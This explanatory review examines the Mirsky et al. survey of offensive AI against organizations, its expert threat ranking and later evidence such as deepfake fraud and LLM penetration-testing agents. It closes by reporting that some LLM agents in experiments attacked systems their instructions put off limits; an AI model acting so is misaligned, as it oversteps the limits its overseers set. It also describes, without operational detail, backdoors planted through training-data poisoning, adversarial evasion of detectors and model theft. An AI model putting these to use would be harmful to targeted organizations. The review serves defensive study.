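# "The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations": the survey and threat ranking by Mirsky and co-authors

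## The study and its classification of AI-enabled attacks

*The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (2021), by Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, surveys how attackers could use artificial intelligence (AI) against companies, hospitals, government agencies and other organizations. Its ten authors reviewed published research, listed things that AI helps an attacker do, and asked experts in AI and cybersecurity to rate them. The first author, Yisroel Mirsky, is a security researcher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. The others came from Ben-Gurion, the University of Cagliari, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Purdue University, Georgia Tech and Microsoft.

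They posted the paper on 30 June 2021. Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2023) published a revised version under the same title in *Computers & Security*. It has an eleventh author, Maura Pintor of Cagliari, a panel of 35 experts instead of 22, and 32 "offensive AI capabilities" instead of 33. Most of the classification carried over with small changes of wording.

### Earlier assessments of AI misuse

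Two groups had already tried to work out how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI. For *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) started from a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford with specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and looked about five years ahead. They divided the threats into digital security (such as automated hacking), physical security (such as drones turned into weapons) and political security (such as mass surveillance and targeted propaganda). They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and some new ones possible, and attacks in general to become more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

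The other assessment came out of a two-day workshop on "AI & Future Crime" in February 2019, which the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London helped to organize. Its 31 delegates came from universities (14), from police, defence and other public bodies (10) and from private companies (7). In small mixed groups they placed possible crimes on a grid running from low to high, and they did this separately for each of four dimensions:

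- harm, the damage to victims or to society;
- criminal profit, meaning how far the crime achieves its aim, whether that is money, terror or a ruined reputation;
- achievability, or how feasible the crime is given the technology, data and access it needs;
- defeatability, which covers the measures that could prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable.

The grid had few places at its ends and many in the middle, so the delegates had to decide which crimes really stood out. The organizers then converted the positions into standardized scores and computed a combined severity for each crime:

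severity = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

A crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and damaging when it does, because the ranking uses the smaller of the two sums. Audio and video impersonation ranked first among 18 crimes. The top six also included driverless vehicles used as weapons and AI-written fake news, neither of which is mainly a problem for a company's security staff.

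Mirsky and colleagues based their questionnaire on these four dimensions, with two changes that affect comparisons between the results. They redefined profit as the attacker's gain from using AI rather than doing the same job without it. They also reversed the defeatability scale, so a high rating means that an attack is easy to stop, whereas at the workshop it meant that a crime was hard to stop.

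Mirsky and his co-authors objected that both predecessors dealt with society as a whole and offered examples and a possible ranking, but no structured account of how an attacker works against an organization and its network. This criticism is fair about structure but less convincing about subject matter, because Brundage and colleagues had already discussed automated spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one victim), synthetic speech for impersonation and the poisoning of training data, all of which return in the 2021 paper. Mirsky and his co-authors added a framework that security teams already used and went through it step by step.

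### Offensive AI and its two forms

Mirsky and colleagues define offensive AI as "the use or abuse of AI to accomplish a malicious ...". "Use" refers to attacks using AI, in which AI is the attacker's tool, as when a fraudster calls an employee in a cloned voice. "Abuse" refers to attacks against AI, in which the target is an AI system that the victim relies on, such as a spam filter or a face scanner. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning.

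The 2023 version of the survey lists five ways an attacker can use AI as a tool: analysis, decision making, generation, prediction and retrieval. For example, cloning a voice is generation, working out what someone typed from the movements of a phone is prediction, and searching social media posts for a disgruntled employee is retrieval. Nearly all the techniques in the survey rely on machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by learning from data. Some techniques are tools for a single job, while others are bots, programs that would complete one or more steps of an attack without a human operator.

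An attack against AI can begin before the victim's system is in use. An attacker who tampers with the training data can make a model useless, or teach it to treat a harmful file as safe whenever a hidden pattern appears. Altering the training software or the finished model can have a similar effect. Once the system is running, the attacker can disguise the inputs, for example by changing a few pixels so that face recognition fails. The attacker may also learn something about the model's design or training data by querying it repeatedly. The success of these attacks depends partly on what the attacker knows. Mirsky and his co-authors think an attacker is unlikely to have complete knowledge of the target system in practice, but that assuming so helps researchers see the worst that could happen.

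The definition of offensive AI is broad enough to include attacks that people can also carry out by hand. Mirsky and co-authors acknowledge this and argue that automation reduces the effort per attack, so the same attacker can strike harder or more often. Only some attacks, such as voice cloning, exist because of AI.

### The kill chain and ATT&CK

An intruder who wants a document from deep inside a company's network usually has to learn about the company, get in, move from machine to machine (lateral movement), find the document and carry it out. Security specialists call this sequence the cyber kill chain. The defender can stop the attack by interrupting any step, but it is better to do so early, because by the time lateral movement has begun, the defender may not know how many machines are affected.

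Mirsky and colleagues took their list of attack steps from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from real incidents. The version for company networks then had 14 steps, or "tactics": reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence (keeping access after the first intrusion), privilege escalation, defense evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control (traffic between the attacker and the compromised machines), exfiltration (getting data out) and impact.

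MITRE has since split the catalogue's defense evasion category into "stealth" and "defense impairment", which brought the total to 15, according to its *Updates* (2026) for April. The survey's own stealth category is older and broader than MITRE's. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October record another release, with new techniques that focus on AI or use it.

A kill chain also helps to explain why an attacker would use AI. Mirsky and colleagues found three motives in the literature, which they call coverage, speed and success. Coverage is the ability to attack more organizations, or more of one organization, with fewer people. Speed saves the attacker time and shortens the stay inside the victim's network, which gives defenders less chance to notice something. Success means that each attempt is more likely to work, for instance because a call is more convincing, the victim is better chosen or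 the network traffic looks ordinary. An automated phishing campaign serves all three motives. Mirsky and colleagues inferred these motives from technical papers about what AI makes possible, and did not interview attackers or study their decisions.

Using AI can also make an attacker easier to detect. Moving a large model into the victim's network or running it there can set off an alarm. Mirsky and co-authors therefore expect attackers to design and test their models elsewhere first, and to weigh effectiveness against the risk of discovery.

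### How the authors built the list

Five academic groups from different institutions divided the ATT&CK tactics among themselves by expertise. Each group considered how attackers had used or could use AI for its tactics, and the groups then checked one another's work. For the 2023 version, they searched peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings for English-language papers on cybersecurity and AI from 1999 on. They also included preprints on AI topics. This left 225 papers. The authors do not report how many papers they rejected, or a protocol that would let another team reproduce the selection.

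Mirsky and co-authors grouped the papers by the capability each would give an attacker, then grouped the capabilities into categories. They compared the result with real cases from the news and from MITRE to check for gaps. A diagram connects each capability to the ATT&CK tactics it would help with. They concluded from this diagram that AI affects every part of the attack model.

That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a line in the diagram shows that AI would directly help with a step but not how much. The evidence behind the lines also varies widely. For spear phishing, the survey cites an actual fraud. For attack coordination, it cites proposals for malware whose copies cooperate like a swarm, one of which it describes as hypothetical. For "point of entry detection", the choice of where to break in, it cites a statistical model that predicts how many intrusions an organization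 will suffer, and suggests that an attacker could train something similar. A capability's place in the classification therefore means that it is technically plausible, but is little evidence that criminals have adopted it. Mirsky and co-authors acknowledged that some capabilities may be impractical, and said they consulted an expert panel for this reason.

### The seven categories

The 2021 diagram contains the following capabilities.

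| Category | Capabilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Phishing campaigns, record tampering, attack coordination, attack adaptation, point of entry detection, next-hop targeting | 6 |
| Campaign resilience | Campaign planning, malware obfuscation, persistent backdoors, virtualization detection | 4 |
| Credential theft | Biometric spoofing, cache mining, implicit key logging, password guessing, side-channel mining | 5 |
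| Exploit development | Reverse engineering, vulnerability detection | 2 |
| Information gathering | Mining of public sources, model theft, spying | 3 |
| Social engineering | Impersonation, persona building, spear phishing, target selection, tracking | 5 |
| Stealth | Covering tracks, evading malware detectors, evading network intrusion detectors, evading insider detection, evading email filters, exfiltration, propagation, scanning | 8 |

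Automation covers work that an attacker would otherwise do by hand. In 2018, IBM researchers demonstrated malware that acts only after it recognizes its intended victim, for example by face or voice. This category also includes record tampering. In 2019, Mirsky and three other researchers showed that deep learning can alter medical scans well enough to fool human observers. Campaign resilience means keeping an operation and its tools working for longer, for instance by rewriting a malicious program so that it does the same thing but its purpose is harder for an analyst to work out.

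Much of the credential theft category concerns side channels, which are physical or technical traces that a device gives off while it works. For example, each key on a keyboard makes a slightly different sound, and researchers have used machine learning to recover typed text from a recording. The category also includes password guessing. Models trained on leaked passwords can propose likely new ones, although Mirsky and colleagues note that such models did poorly on Russian passwords. In exploit development, AI helps an attacker understand software that someone else wrote and find flaws in it. Defenders use the same methods to find and repair flaws, so offensive research is harder to distinguish from ordinary security research in this category than in the others.

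Information gathering includes searching public websites and social media for facts about an organization. It also includes model theft, in which an attacker copies a company's AI model by studying the model's answers. Social engineering, or manipulating people, includes making deepfakes (synthetic but believable audio or video of a real person), building fake online profiles, and picking out the employees most likely to fall for a deception. Stealth, the largest category, includes wording a malicious email so that it gets past a filter and making stolen data look like normal outgoing traffic.

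The categories do not separate attacks using AI from attacks against AI. Biometric spoofing, for example, covers both a voice clone that deceives an authentication system and patterned glasses that exploit a weakness in a face recognition model. The number of entries in a category also does not measure its importance. Stealth has eight entries partly because each kind of detector gets its own, while the single entry for vulnerability detection covers a whole field of research on source code, compiled programs and automated testing.

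The total depends on similar decisions. The table adds up to 33, the number the authors gave in 2021. The text of both versions puts propagation and scanning under one heading, which makes 32 headings. The 2023 version gives the total as 32, but its diagram still lists propagation and scanning separately and so contains 33.

The experts rated yet another list of 32 capabilities. The questionnaire in the 2023 version separates propagation from scanning, merges the two kinds of intrusion detector, and adds information sharing among bots and the generation of web domain names. It leaves out campaign planning and record tampering, so neither has a threat score, although both are in the classification.

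### A cloned-voice fraud in the classification

In 2019, callers using an imitated voice cheated a chief executive out of about $240,000. Mirsky and colleagues cite the case under spear phishing because the callers targeted one person with a voice that person trusted. It is just as clearly impersonation, which they describe as using deepfakes to reproduce someone's voice or face for a scam.

Suppose a criminal group automates the same fraud. Software finds employees who can approve payments, copies the voice of one of each employee's colleagues, and places the calls. Mirsky and co-authors describe almost this scheme under phishing campaigns, which they classify as automation. Each call is still both an impersonation and a spear phishing attempt, so the fraud falls under three capabilities in two categories. If the software also searched public sources for the colleagues' names, the fraud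 would also fall under a fourth capability and a third category.

The fraud also fits the kill chain less well than a network intrusion does. If the victim transfers the money during the call, the attack has succeeded in what the authors count as a single step. The caller never needs to enter the company's network, and the defender has no later stage at which to catch the attacker.

Mirsky and his co-authors deliberately made the categories non-exclusive because an attacker may have several purposes at once. This works well for describing an attack, since putting each crime in a single category would hide some of its parts. Each label for the payment fraud covers a different part of the problem: the false voice, the choice of a particular victim, and the number of calls. A company might respond to these separately, for example by requiring staff to confirm payments through another channel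 and by using a system that detects a burst of similar calls.

This overlap also makes incidents hard to count by capability. An analyst who sorted a year's incidents into the 32 capabilities would count many of them two or three times, so the totals could not serve as shares of all attacks. Expert ratings have a related problem. Someone worried about cloned voices has reason to rate impersonation, spear phishing and phishing campaigns highly, so three high scores may reflect the same worry. Category averages also depend on where each capability is placed. A high rating for phishing campaigns raises the average for automation but not for social engineering, even though the person who answers the phone is deceived in the same way.

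## How the expert panels scored and ranked the threats in 2021 and 2023

To learn which of these capabilities should worry organizations, Mirsky and colleagues surveyed 22 specialists in 2021. Half worked at universities and half for companies or government agencies, in jobs that ranged from chief information security officer to ethics expert. The 2023 panel had 35 members: 16 academics (eight professors and eight research scientists) and 19 people from industry and government. To qualify, they had to work in one of these sectors and have at least two years' experience in both AI and cybersecurity. The authors described the 2021 respondents as experts in both subjects but did not state a rule for qualifying.

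The respondents' employers included MITRE, IBM Research, Airbus, Bosch and Huawei, and in 2023 also Google and the security firm Mandiant. Some respondents came from the authors' own institutions: Microsoft, Purdue, Georgia Tech, Cagliari and Nanyang in both years, and in 2023 also Pluribus One, a security company that one of the authors co-founded. The authors do not report how many respondents came from each organization or how they recruited them.

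The second panel probably includes most or all of the first. In 2021 the authors thanked nine respondents by name, and all nine are among the 14 they thanked in 2023. They do not say that they kept the old answers and added 13 new ones, but the names and totals fit this. The 2023 ranking is therefore better treated as an enlarged version of the first survey than as an independent check on it.

### What the questionnaire asked

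The respondents took 30 to 60 minutes to fill in an online form. Mirsky and colleagues first explained how offensive AI threatens organizations and gave examples of each capability. Respondents then rated every capability from 1 (low) to 7 (high) on the four aspects adapted from the 2019 workshop: profit (P), achievability (A), defeatability (D) and harm (H). They rated profit as if the AI tool already existed, while achievability covered the work and cost of building, training, testing and deploying it. Harm included the effort of dealing with the attack.

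Respondents rated profit relative to attacks that do not use AI. For harm, they rated how harmful an attacker with AI would be in a given task, not how much harm AI would add. A capability could therefore get a high harm rating because the attack was already destructive when people carried it out by hand. The four ratings also overlap. The questionnaire's explanation of harm included the attacker's ability to evade detection, which respondents also judged under defeatability.

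The authors report 204 questions in both versions, but the questionnaire in the 2023 version has 156, with four ratings for each of 32 capabilities and two questions about each of the 14 ATT&CK tactics. The questionnaire left out record tampering and campaign planning, so their absence from the rankings does not mean that the experts thought them harmless.

### The threat score

Mirsky and colleagues first rescaled the ratings from the range 1–7 to the range 0–1, then combined them in three steps:

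M = (P + A) / 2

R = M / D

T = H × R

M is the attacker's motivation, R is the risk and T is the threat score. The authors reasoned that attackers favour methods that are both rewarding and feasible, that an easy defence cancels out even a strong motivation, and that a likely attack with no consequences poses little threat.

For example, a capability might be rated 6 for profit, 5 for achievability, 3 for defeatability and 6 for harm. One way to rescale these ratings is to subtract 1 from each and divide by 6, so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1. Profit is then 0.83, achievability 0.67, defeatability 0.33 and harm 0.83. Motivation, the average of profit and achievability, is 0.75. Dividing motivation by defeatability gives a risk of 2.25, and multiplying risk by harm gives a threat score of about 1.88.

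Mirsky and co-authors call a capability a significant threat if its score is above 1, which means that harm times motivation (H × M) is greater than defeatability (D). Since harm cannot exceed 1 after rescaling, motivation must be greater than defeatability, and by a larger factor when harm is lower. At a harm of 0.5, for example, motivation must be more than twice defeatability. The model assumes that an adversary will attempt the attack when M > D, and the authors did not compare this assumption with data on what attackers do.

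Because motivation is an average, a capability with 7 for profit and 1 for achievability gets the same motivation as one with 4 for both, even though the first is a very useful tool that almost nobody could build. The authors defend this by saying that some attackers may be tempted to try anyway. The 2019 workshop's severity formula has a similar weakness. It adds achievability to defeatability, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other.

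The paper does not give the rescaling formula, and the choice of formula can decide whether a capability counts as significant. For example, a capability rated 5 for harm, 5 for profit, 4 for achievability and 3.3 for defeatability has a threat score of about 1.01 if each rating is rescaled by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, but 0.97 if each is divided by 7. The choice can also change the ranking. A capability rated 6 for harm, profit and achievability and 3.5 for defeatability scores 1.67 by the first method and 1.47 by the second. One rated 4.5 for the first three and 2 for defeatability scores 2.04 and 1.45, so it ranks above the other capability by the first method and slightly below it by the second.

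The first method fits the authors' description better because it turns a rating of 1 into 0, whereas dividing by 7 turns it into 0.14. But if a defeatability rating becomes 0, the formula divides by zero. Averaging the ratings before applying the formula would avoid this, as long as at least one respondent rated defeatability above 1. The authors do not say whether they did that or calculated a score for each respondent and then averaged the scores.

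The two procedures can give different results. Suppose two experts both give 5 for harm, profit and achievability, but one gives 2 for defeatability and the other gives 6. Dividing by 7 and using the average defeatability of 4 produces a threat score of 0.89. Calculating each expert's score separately gives 1.79 and 0.60, which average 1.19. The capability would then be a significant threat if the scores were calculated separately, but not if defeatability were averaged first.

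### The overall rankings

Mirsky and colleagues found 23 significant threats in 2021, and they found 19 with the larger panel. The ten highest threat scores in the ranking charts were as follows.

| Rank | 2021 (22 experts) | 2023 (35 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impersonation | Impersonation |
| 2 | Spear phishing | Spear phishing |
| 3 | Model theft | Phishing campaigns |
| 4 | Biometric spoofing | Persona building |
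| 5 | Persona building | Vulnerability detection |
| 6 | Phishing campaigns | Biometric spoofing |
| 7 | Reverse engineering | Mining of public sources |
| 8 | Malware obfuscation | Model theft |
| 9 | Attack adaptation | Malware obfuscation |
| 10 | Mining of public sources | Attack adaptation |

Nine of the top ten capabilities were the same in 2021 and 2023. Vulnerability detection, which rose from 12th to 5th, replaced reverse engineering, which fell from 7th to 17th. It is a little surprising that they moved in opposite directions, because both are ways of analysing someone else's software and an attacker may well use them together. Evasion of intrusion detection rose from 22nd to 12th. No capability entered the significant group, and four dropped out: information sharing among bots, persistent backdoors, point of entry detection and exfiltration.

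If the authors kept the original 22 sets of answers, 13 additional people were enough to move some capabilities by ten places, which would suggest that many scores in the middle of the list were close together. Alternatively, some of the original respondents may have changed their minds, or the new ones may have had quite different views. Neither version includes the individual ratings, which would settle the question.

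Phishing campaigns ranked high in both years even though the experts thought them relatively easy to defeat. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that the experts were thinking of volume, since if AI lets an attacker make many more and better attempts, a few will succeed even when defenders stop 99% of them. Scanning and cache mining (searching a device's stored data for passwords and similar secrets) were at the bottom of the 2021 chart. The authors reason that such activity inside the victim's network carries a high risk of detection for little gain.

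Parts of the manuscript of the 2023 version still match the 2021 results, probably because the authors did not update them. The authors describe model theft as one of the top three threats and biometric spoofing as the fourth, but these rank eighth and sixth in the new ranking chart. They also call scanning and cache mining the least significant threats, although propagation (spreading through a network) is now last and covering tracks second to last. A separate chart of the four ratings is supposed to follow the order of the threat scores but keeps the 2021 order. The ranking chart is the better guide to the 2023 results, and it matches the authors' list of main findings, which puts evasion of intrusion detection 12th. The journal may have corrected some of these errors before printing.

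The 2021 paper is also inconsistent, though less so. Its summary gives 24 significant threats out of 33, while the results section gives 23, or 72%, which is correct only if the total is 32. The summary also describes evasion of intrusion detection as the least threatening of the 24, but in the chart it is 22nd, one place above evasion of insider detection.

### Differences between industry and academia

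The authors also published separate top tens for the two halves of each panel. "Industry" here includes the respondents from government.

| Rank | Industry 2021 | Academia 2021 | Industry 2023 | Academia 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse engineering | Biometric spoofing | Impersonation | Impersonation |
| 2 | Impersonation | Impersonation | Spear phishing | Biometric spoofing |
| 3 | Model theft | Spear phishing | Phishing campaigns | Target selection |
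| 4 | Spear phishing | Model theft | Persona building | Spear phishing |
| 5 | Persona building | Mining of public sources | Vulnerability detection | Mining of public sources |
| 6 | Phishing campaigns | Spying | Reverse engineering | Vulnerability detection |
| 7 | Information sharing | Target selection | Evasion of intrusion detection | Spying |
| 8 | Malware obfuscation | Side-channel mining | Mining of public sources | Persona building |
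| 9 | Vulnerability detection | Attack coordination | Password guessing | Phishing campaigns |
| 10 | Password guessing | Attack adaptation | Attack adaptation | Model theft |

In 2021 the two groups' lists had only three capabilities in common: impersonation, spear phishing and model theft. Impersonation came first overall because both groups ranked it second. By 2023 the lists shared six capabilities, and both groups ranked the same capability first.

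A threat that one group ranked high could still rank low in the combined result. In 2023, the academics ranked target selection (picking out the employees who are easiest to deceive) third. It came only 20th overall and missed the threshold for a significant threat, so the industry respondents must have rated it far lower. Industry ranked reverse engineering sixth, but it came 17th overall.

Mirsky and colleagues suggest that academics may be thinking about future threats, while people in industry concentrate on what they have already seen. On biometric spoofing, they suggest that academics know how easily machine learning can be fooled, whereas companies seldom rely on biometric security. Industry respondents may also worry more about software flaws and deceived employees because they can't control them. These explanations are plausible, but the questionnaire asked respondents only to rate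 the threats, not to explain their ratings.

In both versions, the academics' average scores were above 1 in all seven categories, while the industry averages were below 1 for stealth, credential theft and campaign resilience. Academics did not necessarily see more danger in every category, because people also use rating scales differently. With this formula, someone who gives all four aspects the same high rating produces a higher threat score than someone who gives them all the same middling one. Under the first rescaling method, a 4 for every aspect gives a score of 0.5, and a 6 for every aspect gives 0.83.

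The two groups agreed that the three most threatening categories were social engineering, information gathering and exploit development. In the 2021 paper, exploit development comes first in the text but third in the chart, where social engineering has the highest overall average. In the 2023 paper, social engineering comes first in both.

### How much the panels can support

Mirsky and colleagues acknowledged that 22 respondents was a small number and explained that experts in both AI and cybersecurity are busy and hard to reach. They estimated a margin of error of about 20%, assuming a population of 100,000 eligible experts and a 95% confidence level. They added that the respondents came from various major universities and companies and that their answers differed relatively little.

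The margin of error does not apply to this kind of survey. According to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), such a margin is valid only if everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Nothing in Mirsky and co-authors' paper indicates that they chose respondents at random. The 20% figure is also roughly what the standard formula gives for a yes-or-no question put to 22 randomly chosen people, whereas the threat score combines four averages. Even with a random sample, each half of the 2021 panel would have had a wider margin, about 30 percentage points, because AAPOR bases a subgroup's margin on the subgroup's own size.

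The authors dropped the margin of error in 2023. They repeated that such experts are scarce, and argued more modestly that the panel's diversity still made the results a meaningful insight into opinion in academia and industry. This is a reasonable defence of the survey as a way to find out what informed people were worried about, since a varied panel is less likely to reflect the concerns of a single employer. But diversity does not show how closely the respondents resemble other experts, and it gives little reason to trust small differences in rank.

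The answers also varied more than the authors' remark suggests. The published standard deviations are for the questions about attack steps, and were roughly 1.0 to 1.6 points on a seven-point scale in 2021. If the ratings of capabilities varied as much, the average of 22 answers would have a standard error of about 0.2 to 0.3 points, even if the respondents were a random sample. In the earlier example, raising the average defeatability from 3.3 to 3.6 lowers the score from 1.01 to 0.90. Noise of this size in one average rating could therefore move a borderline capability across the threshold.

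A more basic objection to the arithmetic is that the ratings are ordinal, so they put things in order but do not fix the distance between them. A harm of 6 is worse than a harm of 3, but nothing in the questionnaire makes it twice as bad. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a critique of IT security risk scores, points out that multiplication and division are undefined for such data. Letters would carry the same information as the numbers, and letters cannot be multiplied. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) adds that if a scale includes zero, one zero rating can cancel all the others. A harm rating of 1 would have this effect under the first rescaling method.

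In medical physics, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) raises the same objection to a score that multiplies three ratings, and extends it to averaging the ratings of different people. Many researchers do average seven-point ratings, and the result can be a useful summary. But a threat score of 1.5 does not mean 50% more threat than a score of 1, and the threshold of 1 has no natural meaning outside the formula.

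The top rankings depend less on the formula. According to the authors, impersonation and spear phishing combined high profit, easy implementation, weak defences and great harm, so any formula that rises with profit, achievability and harm and falls with defeatability would put them near the top. Impersonation also came first or second in both halves of both panels.

The paper states that respondents gave their personal views, not those of their employers. Press coverage made the results seem more authoritative than they were. VentureBeat reported that "organizations told the researchers" which threats they considered most serious, and mentioned IBM, Airbus and Huawei.

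The questionnaire's wording added to the overlap between capabilities. Its examples of impersonation included fake online social profiles, which also fall under persona building, and its example of a phishing campaign was automatically producing spear phishing emails and calls. Impersonation, persona building, spear phishing and phishing campaigns took the first four places in the 2023 chart, and this result is best read as a single strong concern about AI-assisted deception of employees.

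## What the authors forecast and what had happened by the end of 2026

Besides rating capabilities, the experts judged where in an attack AI would matter most. For each of the 14 ATT&CK steps, Mirsky and colleagues asked them how strongly they agreed with two statements: that AI is more useful to the attacker than conventional methods, and that it benefits the attacker more than the defender. Answers ran from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), with 0 as neutral.

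### The ratings of the attack steps

The average answers lie between about −0.5 and 2 in both versions, so the panels leaned towards the attacker, but not strongly. They thought AI helped attackers most in the first three steps: reconnaissance, resource development and initial access. The authors say this is because attackers do this work outside the victim's network, where tools are easier to develop and the risk is lower. The experts also saw a considerable advantage for attackers in defense evasion, because they thought defenders had no good way to prevent attacks against AI.

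For most steps, the panels thought an attacker with AI would have a modest advantage over a defender with AI. The exceptions were execution, persistence and privilege escalation, where they thought AI would do more to help defenders detect the intruder. Mirsky and colleagues reasoned that a defender can train and test a model on the network it has to protect, while an attacker cannot. Their forecast about autonomous attacks depends on the same reasoning.

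*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that ATT&CK's tactics are not a sequence and that an attacker may skip some or jump back and forth between them, so "first" is only approximate here. Reconnaissance clearly belongs near the start of an attack and impact near the end, but the order of the steps between them is much looser than the numbering suggests.

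### Five forecasts without a date

Mirsky and colleagues made five main forecasts in 2021:

- deepfake phishing would increase;
- attackers would run many fast campaigns in place of a few covert ones;
- defenders would have to automate their own work in response;
- AI incidents would increase only at the front and back of the attack model, meaning reconnaissance, resource development and impact;
- bots able to work autonomously inside varied, complex networks were unlikely in the near future.

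They dated the last two forecasts only as "over the next few years" and "in the near future", and gave no quantities or probabilities. Any rise in deepfake phishing would satisfy the first forecast.

The 2023 version repeats all five forecasts with slight rewording. Its manuscript is dated 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. If "the next few years" means three, the 2021 forecasts should be judged as of mid-2024 and those in the 2023 version as of the start of 2026. The verdict on the autonomy forecast depends heavily on which date is used.

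*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, a July 2025 paper by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien in Vienna, reviews two years of work with large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT. It treats the survey as a description of the field before LLMs and concludes that the new models have fulfilled some of the survey's predictions.

### Deepfake fraud and AI-written phishing

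Mirsky and colleagues' forecast of more deepfakes came true early. They expected the increase because the technology was mature, exploited trust, and was new enough as a phishing tactic to catch people off guard. In the 2023 version, they cited an October 2021 news report that fraudsters had cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million, compared with about $240,000 in the voice fraud of 2019.

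One of the best-documented later cases involved Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video meeting in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee then sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers. As in 2019, the fraudsters did not have to break into the company's network.

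The effect is harder to see in official statistics. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center tracks "business email compromise", in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Reported losses were about $2.4 billion in 2021, $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024, from roughly 20,000 to 22,000 complaints a year. These totals do not separate the frauds that used AI, and many victims never file a complaint. Neither losses nor complaints surged through 2024, though AI could still have made individual frauds more convincing.

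A controlled trial gives better evidence of what AI adds to a written message. In 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 participants in four groups of about 25. In the group that received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked on the link. The rate was 54% for tailored emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for emails that the AI produced with a person's help.

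With groups this small, each of the three higher rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the trial cannot show whether the experts or the AI did better. But the gap between generic and tailored emails is too large to be due to chance. Automation therefore lets an attacker send emails of near-expert quality to many more targets, which is what Mirsky and colleagues meant by coverage. However, the trial did not test cloned voices, and it measured clicks, which are only the first step in a compromise.

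### More campaigns, and more automated defence

Mirsky and colleagues thought that attackers might give up stealth and overwhelm a defender's response team with thousands of attempts, hoping that one would succeed. Testing this properly would require data on how many attempts each attacker makes, but crime statistics mostly count complaints.

The available evidence supports the part of the forecast about attackers reaching more organizations. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (May 2026) describes attackers who often add AI to methods they already used. Because automated research is inexpensive, a small or medium-sized company no longer has to be a valuable target to receive a tailored attack. According to the paper, the immediate danger in phishing and impersonation is scale and credibility, not necessarily AI that carries out a whole intrusion alone. This is close to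 what Mirsky and colleagues expected, but it does not show that attackers have given up covert operations.

Defenders have automated more of their work. Google began using AI in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service for open-source software, in August 2023. By November 2024, according to Happe and Cito, the company had reported 26 vulnerabilities found with AI's help. That month, Google also disclosed that an AI agent from another of its projects had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

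It is less clear whether attackers' bots forced defenders to do this. Google's projects look for flaws before anyone exploits them, and would be worthwhile even if no attacker used AI. Mirsky and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey of 309 business leaders in which 96% of the organizations were already investing in protection against AI-powered attacks, so this forecast partly described something that was already happening.

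The experts' view that AI favours attackers in most steps remains unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations, but that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

### Incidents at the start and end of the chain

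For several years, most known misuse did occur early in the attack chain. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and sorts them by phase. These attempts did not necessarily lead to successful attacks. The reconnaissance examples include research on published software flaws and on target organizations' infrastructure and staff.

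Happe and Cito found a similar pattern in the misuse reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Attackers used LLMs to gather information, much like search engines, to write and debug malware, and to generate phishing text. The models made this work faster, but attackers did not use them to invent new kinds of attack. Happe and Cito concluded that the survey's predictions about social engineering, exploit development and information gathering had come true.

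Mirsky and co-authors also forecast that incidents would increase "only" at the front and back of an attack, which turned out to be wrong. By mid-2025 there were reports of AI being used in the middle of real intrusions. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) reports second-hand that Google had seen Chinese and Iranian groups ask its Gemini model about privilege escalation, lateral movement and evasion, and then use the answers in live operations. People still carried out these steps themselves, using AI for advice.

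Less evidence supports the forecast about the end of the attack chain. The authors' example was record tampering, which Happe and Cito do not mention among the misuse they found. Using AI to tamper with records was technically plausible in 2021, but attackers seem to have found AI more useful for ordinary work.

### Autonomous attacks, from prototypes to a real campaign

The first LLM prototypes for attacking computer systems appeared in 2023, in research on penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. These prototypes worked on single machines that researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. By February 2025, a team that included Happe had tested one on a realistic company network built on Microsoft's Active Directory, which manages users and their access rights. Happe and Cito write that research has covered four of the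 survey's automation capabilities well: attack adaptation, attack coordination, next-hop targeting and point of entry detection. Academic prototypes also covered lateral movement and privilege escalation, but industry was not yet using them for these tasks.

Happe and Cito thought the models were skilled enough but unreliable. The same prototype found different routes through the same test network on different runs. Separately, a researcher ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on part of the Linux kernel, and it correctly identified a previously unknown flaw in eight of the runs. In the experiments on the company network, some models attacked systems that their instructions had explicitly put off limits.

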